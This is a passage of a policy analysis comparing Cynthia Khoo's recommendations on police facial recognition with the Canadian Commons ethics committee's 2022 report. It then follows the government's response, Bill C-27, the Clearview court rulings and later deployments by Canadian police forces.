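Stairs said Toronto police work under the Identification of Criminals Act. An inquiry could examine, across all forces, whether the Act covers later face searches as well as the photographs. Khoo told James Bezan, a Conservative member, that an inquiry could also analyze the constitutional and human rights issues in much more depth than her team had managed.

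Some of the letter's proposals hardly need an inquiry. A police force can at any time delete the photographs of people it never charged. By May 2022, the privacy commissioners' final guidance already advised police to remove faceprints that no longer met the criteria for inclusion.

### Oversight and disclosure to the accused

If police did adopt facial recognition, Khoo wanted public notice, impact assessments and consultation to come before they used it. She gave authorization by a judge as her example of independent oversight.

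Robertson and Khoo's letter is more specific, calling for judicial authorization of investigative one-to-many searches and independent audits of how police manage faceprints. Police would also have to publish their search procedures, match thresholds, accuracy tests, supplier agreements and the legal authority they relied on. The commissioners' draft said police "should" publish this kind of information, and the letter asks the commissioners to change "should" to "must".

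Toronto's police board had adopted some of this in its February 2022 policy on artificial intelligence. The policy treats facial recognition as high risk, so the force has to show a real need for a new tool and plan for the risks of bias and intrusion. It then has to track the effects for at least two years. Thomasen objected that the policy still assumes police will have such tools and can manage the harms. It also leaves the decisions with the police and their board.

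Police witnesses relied heavily on human review of matches, but Farooq doubted that this was enough. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he said that reviewers belong to police agencies with their own problems of systemic racism. He wanted police to take their evidence to a judge, much as they do for a search warrant. This would slow down urgent cases, so a workable law would probably need an emergency procedure, which would also need oversight after *Tse*.

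Khoo also told the committee that accused people should learn whether police had used such technology in their cases and have a chance to respond. In their letter, she and Robertson asked for regular public reporting as well as disclosure in individual cases, so that public knowledge would not depend on defendants. Most Canadian criminal cases never go to trial, so a defence lawyer may never test the evidence. Some innocent people plead guilty, for instance because they cannot get bail and a plea will get them out of custody sooner. Many defendants cannot get a lawyer at all.

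### Police and private suppliers

Khoo's fourth recommendation addressed a gap in the Charter, which restricts police but not companies. If the Charter barred police from building a database of everyone's face without lawful authority, a company could still copy the faces from the internet and sell police the results of a search. Khoo said that unless the law held the company to public standards, police could "do indirectly what the Constitution bars them from doing directly".

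Therrien made a similar argument about the Privacy Act, but it covered only what federal institutions may collect, while Khoo's constitutional argument would also cover municipal police. Her argument applies well to Clearview, which supplied both the software and billions of photographs. It is weaker when police use a company's software to search their own mugshots, because they already hold the data. Khoo's better objection in that case is that trade secrets can prevent a defendant or an auditor from examining how the software works.

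She gave Damien Kurek, another Conservative member, three ways to reduce these risks:

1. Police can avoid commercial vendors altogether. Her example was a publicly funded police analytics lab in Saskatchewan that built its own technology. ETHI's report describes this as facial recognition, but Khoo did not say that it was.
2. If police do buy from a company, they can refuse any supplier that will not waive its trade secrets for independent audits, and write privacy duties into the contract.
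3. They can disclose a planned purchase while it is still out to tender, so that the public can comment.

Contract terms would have done little about Clearview, because most of the RCMP's accounts were free trials. Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher who spoke later the same day, wanted a public registry of such trials. Khoo's wording would also allow this kind of rule, since she said suppliers should be "contractually bound or otherwise held" to public standards.

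Lisa Hepfner, a Liberal member, asked how Parliament should improve PIPEDA. Khoo said the most useful change would be to give the Privacy Commissioner power to issue orders and fines. The Act already prohibited what Clearview did, and what Facebook did in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but the commissioner had to go to court to force a company to obey. Khoo also mentioned a remedy from the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission had begun ordering companies to delete both illicitly collected data and the algorithms built on it.

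Order-making powers would not guarantee that a foreign company would obey. Quebec's regulator already had them, and Clearview was in court disputing the regulator's authority over an American firm. Stronger powers under PIPEDA would apply only to companies, so the commissioner still could not order the RCMP to stop a search. Therrien asked for binding powers under the Privacy Act as well.

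## What the committee adopted and what followed

The House of Commons ethics committee published its report on 4 October 2022, just over six months after Khoo testified. It made 19 recommendations to the federal government. According to Law360 Canada, Pat Kelly, the committee's Conservative chair, said members of all four parties on the committee supported the recommendations. Like Khoo, the committee called for a moratorium, but its proposed moratorium did not cover the Toronto and Calgary police, the two forces she had identified as established users of facial recognition.

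### Her proposals beside the committee's

The table compares Khoo's four recommendations, and three further requests she made when members questioned her, with the recommendations published by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. Numbers in brackets are the committee's own.

| What Khoo asked for | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|
| A judicial inquiry into police reuse of mugshots and similar data | Nothing |
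| A national moratorium on police use | A moratorium for federal police and "Canadian industries", with two exceptions (18) |
| Public notice and comment, consultation and independent oversight | Policy measures that "could include" all of these (10) |
| Algorithmic impact assessments | Impact assessments filed with the Privacy Commissioner before use (12), and a role for civil society in algorithmic ones (7) |
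| Public-interest standards for companies that supply police | A duty on federal bodies to make sure their suppliers act lawfully (1) and to disclose new tools, including free trials (5) |
| Waivers of trade secrets for independent audits | Nothing |
| Disclosure to accused people | Nothing |
| Power for the Privacy Commissioner to issue orders and fines | Meaningful penalties (16), and powers to audit and make orders on facial recognition (18) |

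Recommendation 10 comes closest to what Khoo asked for. It repeats her request for "immediate and advance public notice and public comment" word for word, and it includes the consultation with marginalised groups and the independent oversight she had proposed. But it says only that government policy "could include" these measures, so a government could leave out all of them and still claim to have followed the recommendation.

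In Recommendation 1, the committee asked the government to amend section 4 of the Privacy Act so that federal institutions must ensure that anyone who gives them personal information has acted lawfully. This would settle the dispute between the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner over Clearview. It would also address part of Khoo's concern about private suppliers, but it puts the duty on the federal buyer, and she wanted to bind the company as well. The amendment would not apply to municipal police.

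The committee went further than Khoo on one point. She had confined her requests to policing, but Recommendation 17 would prohibit anyone covered by the two federal privacy laws from capturing images of Canadians, online or in public places, to fill facial recognition databases.

The committee adopted almost none of Khoo's proposal for an inquiry into mugshots. Its report mentions a judicial inquiry, but describes it as a general study of what police should be allowed to do during a moratorium. The report omits Khoo's question about reusing mugshots, which applied directly to the searches Toronto police were already running.

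The committee left out her test for ending the moratorium too. None of its 19 recommendations mentions necessity or proportionality, although Daniel Therrien, then Privacy Commissioner, had also asked for both.

### A moratorium with a narrow reach

The report describes the moratorium in three ways. Its summary refers to a moratorium on facial recognition "in Canada", and its conclusion calls for a "national pause", particularly for police. Recommendation 18, the text the government had to answer, calls for a "federal moratorium" on use of the technology by federal police services and Canadian industries.

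The difference matters because a federal moratorium would cover the RCMP, presumably even where it polices towns and provinces under contract, but not the police forces in Toronto, Calgary, Edmonton, York or Peel.

By October 2022 the RCMP no longer used Clearview, and the two tools it had disclosed that July, Spotlight and Traffic Jam, were for finding victims. Unless the RCMP qualified for an exception, the committee's moratorium would have stopped those searches, which were among the easiest uses of facial recognition to defend. But municipal police could have continued searching mugshots for suspects, a use Khoo had questioned more closely.

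The two exceptions weaken it further. Police or companies could use facial recognition after "confirmed consultation" with the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC) or with a judge's authorization. A judge can refuse a request, but consultation, in its ordinary meaning, only requires police to ask for the commissioner's opinion, which they could then ignore. The RCMP was already working with the OPC on its programme for vetting new technology, and Gordon Sage, an RCMP director general, told the committee that one of the force's members worked in the OPC's office. The RCMP might therefore have met the consultation condition fairly easily.

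The moratorium restricted companies more broadly than anything Khoo had proposed. The recommendation does not distinguish between searching a crowd for a face and checking that a customer is who she says she is. Read literally, it would require a bank to consult the OPC before letting customers log in with their faces. Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association had told the committee that unlocking a phone with facial recognition may pose relatively little risk to privacy if the phone has proper protections.

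The committee could reach municipal police through the Criminal Code. Tamir Israel, a lawyer at the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic, recommended amending it to limit police use of facial recognition to investigations of serious crimes. In Recommendation 11, the committee asked the government to define acceptable uses "in appropriate legislation" and to prohibit others, including mass surveillance. That legislation could be the Criminal Code, but the committee did not say so.

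### How much of the list came from Khoo

The shared phrase in Recommendation 10 is good evidence that whoever drafted the recommendation worked from Khoo's statement. The committee might still have recommended something similar without her, because Carole Piovesan and other witnesses also wanted the public to have a say before police adopted the technology.

Other recommendations appear to come from other witnesses. Under Recommendation 18, oversight should include "proactive engagement measures", authorization of whole programmes or notice before use, and powers to audit and make orders. Therrien had given the committee the same list in nearly the same words. Recommendation 19, on accuracy, retention and transparency, repeats another of his points. The recommendations for a public registry of algorithmic tools, disclosure of free trials and a role for civil society in impact assessments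 resemble proposals by Ana Brandusescu, the AI governance researcher.

The report's summary says that a majority of witnesses recommended a moratorium, but the footnote listing them names only 11 of the 33, along with five written briefs. Even 11 is too many to credit the recommendation to Khoo alone. She spoke first and had published the idea in 2020, which may have helped shape the study, but the report does not explain how members reached their decision.

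In two places the report also changes what she said about a moratorium:

- Her possible ban "in some cases" became one "in some cities", which turns a point about types of use into one about places.
- She had said only that there "may well be really good arguments" for a moratorium in other sectors, according to the committee's transcript. The report says she thought a moratorium in other sectors "would be appropriate".

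The second change is more important, because the committee went on to include Canadian industries in its moratorium. Khoo's actual answer only weakly supports that decision. McPhail gave it better support when she said a general moratorium would be useful because private companies sell these tools to public bodies.

### Praise and disappointment

Khoo welcomed the report. In an interview with Law360 Canada, she called the moratorium its most impactful recommendation and said it would be "irresponsible" to let use of the technology continue without rules or national research into the harms. She also praised the recommendations on public transparency, some of which cover algorithmic tools in general. She valued advance notice because people cannot comment on a system they have not heard about.

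She also advised criminal lawyers and judges that courts should treat predictive technologies as novel science, which has to pass a legal test before a court admits it as evidence. This could give defendants some of the protection that the committee's list left out, but only in certain cases. If police use a face match as a lead and then build their case on other evidence, prosecutors may never ask a court to admit the match.

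Her colleagues at the Citizen Lab were more critical. In *A Good Start*, published on 11 November 2022, they praised the committee for including companies in the moratorium and for proposing to ban mass surveillance. But they called the moratorium "unfortunately narrow" and expected it to have little practical effect unless it also covered provincial, regional and municipal police. They warned that cooperation between the RCMP and local forces could make it "trivial to circumvent", since an RCMP officer who could not run a search might ask a municipal force to run it. They hoped that provinces and cities would adopt their own moratoriums.

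The group also objected to exceptions for national security, which appear in three of the transparency recommendations: those on the public registry, the disclosure of newly acquired tools and the disclosure of bias. Citizen Lab pointed out that federal courts had repeatedly criticised security agencies for breaching their duty to be candid with judges. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing details of a tool could help a suspect avoid it. But the recommendations do not specify who would decide when national security requires secrecy, so an agency might be able to decide this for its own software.

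The group's last complaint was that the committee had done more to publicise deals between police and companies than to prevent the harm those deals cause. This is a fair criticism of the recommendations on procurement but a less fair one of the whole list, because Recommendations 1 and 17 would restrict how companies and federal bodies obtain people's images.

Philippe Dufresne, who had succeeded Therrien as Privacy Commissioner, also welcomed the report. IT World Canada quoted him as saying it confirmed the "pressing necessity" of regulating facial recognition and artificial intelligence.

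### What the government promised

The Government of Canada replied in a letter signed by Industry Minister François-Philippe Champagne. It explicitly agreed with only two of the 19 recommendations, one on telling the public about facial recognition at airports and the other on improving the federal directive on automated decisions. It was less committal about most of the others, "acknowledging" a recommendation or agreeing that its subject was important.

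In its response, the government "acknowledges" Recommendation 18, which called for a moratorium, but neither accepts nor rejects it. It says that the Privacy Act already governs how federal institutions use personal information, and that the justice department was reviewing the Act. Possible changes included mandatory privacy impact assessments, a power for the commissioner to audit federal bodies, and binding agreements between the commissioner and those bodies. Such an agreement would need the RCMP's consent, unlike an order to stop using a tool. The response included no measure to pause searches during the review.

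Responding to Recommendation 10, which contains Khoo's wording, the government agreed that strong policies were important and said it already had them. It relied mainly on the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, whose internal rules require federal departments to test for bias and to tell "clients" when a service is automated. The government said the directive "could potentially apply" to facial recognition in administrative decisions, and that future reviews could explore specific rules for the technology.

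These rules are poorly suited to police work. They cover services, such as benefit applications, in which people know they are dealing with the government. Someone whose face appears in a police search is not a client and usually doesn't know about the search. The directive also did not guarantee the public a chance to comment before police adopted a system, which was central to Khoo's proposal.

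The government also cited its Directive on Privacy Impact Assessment, which requires federal bodies to assess the risks of certain uses of personal information and usually to publish a summary. The directive took effect in 2010, according to the committee's report, years before RCMP members started using Clearview in 2019. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group had told the committee that agencies often failed to do these assessments or kept them secret. If he was right, restating the requirement would change little without better enforcement.

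The Government of Canada's answer on free trials left the clearest gap. Federal institutions already had to disclose contracts worth more than $10,000, and the government had no plans to lower that threshold. It said that a one-off free trial involves no acquisition to report. Most of the RCMP's Clearview accounts were free trials, so the public still would not have learned about them under this approach.

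When the committee asked for penalties against police who break the rules, the government replied that most Canadian forces are provincial or municipal and answer mainly to provincial law. That is correct, and it is part of the reason the committee addressed its moratorium to federal police. The government also declined to commit to a moratorium for the RCMP, but provincial jurisdiction does not explain that decision because the RCMP is a federal force.

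### Bill C-27 and the courts

Eleven of the government's 19 answers relied at least partly on Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022. The bill would have replaced the privacy rules in PIPEDA with a new Consumer Privacy Protection Act. The Privacy Commissioner could have issued binding orders to companies and recommended fines. A new tribunal could have set those fines as high as $10 million or 3 per cent of a company's global turnover, whichever was greater. These changes would largely have met Khoo's main request for PIPEDA.

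The bill would also have created an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with rules for "high-impact" systems. The government presented the Act as its answer to Recommendation 11, which asked for a law defining acceptable uses of facial recognition. But the committee's report had already noted that the Act's obligations would not apply to government institutions, so even if Parliament had passed it, it would not have set limits on the RCMP's use of facial recognition.

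Civil society groups also criticised the bill's parts on companies. In November 2023 the Right2YourFace Coalition, a group of Canadian organisations and researchers, objected in an open letter that the bill did not classify biometric information, such as faceprints, as sensitive. The government had argued that existing guidance already treated it as sensitive and that it expected similar guidance under the new law. The coalition wanted the protection in the statute so that a later change in guidance could not remove it.

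Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session. PIPEDA remained in force, and the commissioner still had to go to court to make a company obey.

Provincial regulators could already issue orders. In December 2024 the Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld the provincial commissioner's order against Clearview, rejecting the company's argument that the province's privacy law could not apply to an American business. In May 2025 Alberta's Court of King's Bench also held that provincial law applied to Clearview.

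But the Alberta court also sided partly with the company, finding that the province's narrow exception for publicly available information violated freedom of expression because the consent rules would also cover ordinary search engines. The ruling concerned Alberta's law and does not bind courts interpreting PIPEDA. It still complicates the federal approach, since the government had told the committee that a similarly narrow exception would help protect Canadians from companies like Clearview. Lawmakers may need to restrict face databases directly, as Recommendation 17 proposed, instead of relying on a general rule about public information.

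### Police use after the report

Meanwhile, municipal and regional police went ahead with facial recognition. In May 2024 the York and Peel forces announced that they had started using a shared system from Idemia, a French company, to compare images from investigations with their mugshot databases. Sharing a system can save money and help police follow suspects across municipal boundaries, but it exposes more people to a false match in each search.

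Edmonton police went further in December 2025 by testing facial recognition on body cameras made by Axon, an American company. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, which compared the faces of people they encountered with a watch list of about 7,000. The list included people police had flagged as potentially dangerous and people wanted on serious warrants. Officers received no alerts during their shifts, and the force reviewed the matches afterwards.

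Toronto's searches start with an image connected to a crime, whereas the Edmonton software could check people who weren't suspected of anything, just because they had come near an officer. A watch list limits whom the system can name, but the camera still has to scan other people's faces to find those on it. The trial therefore came much closer to the loss of everyday anonymity that Khoo had warned about.

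Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said she received the Edmonton police's privacy impact assessment on the day they announced the trial, too late to review it beforehand. Khoo's moratorium would have made Edmonton police wait for McLeod's review, but the committee's would not have, because it applied only to federal forces.
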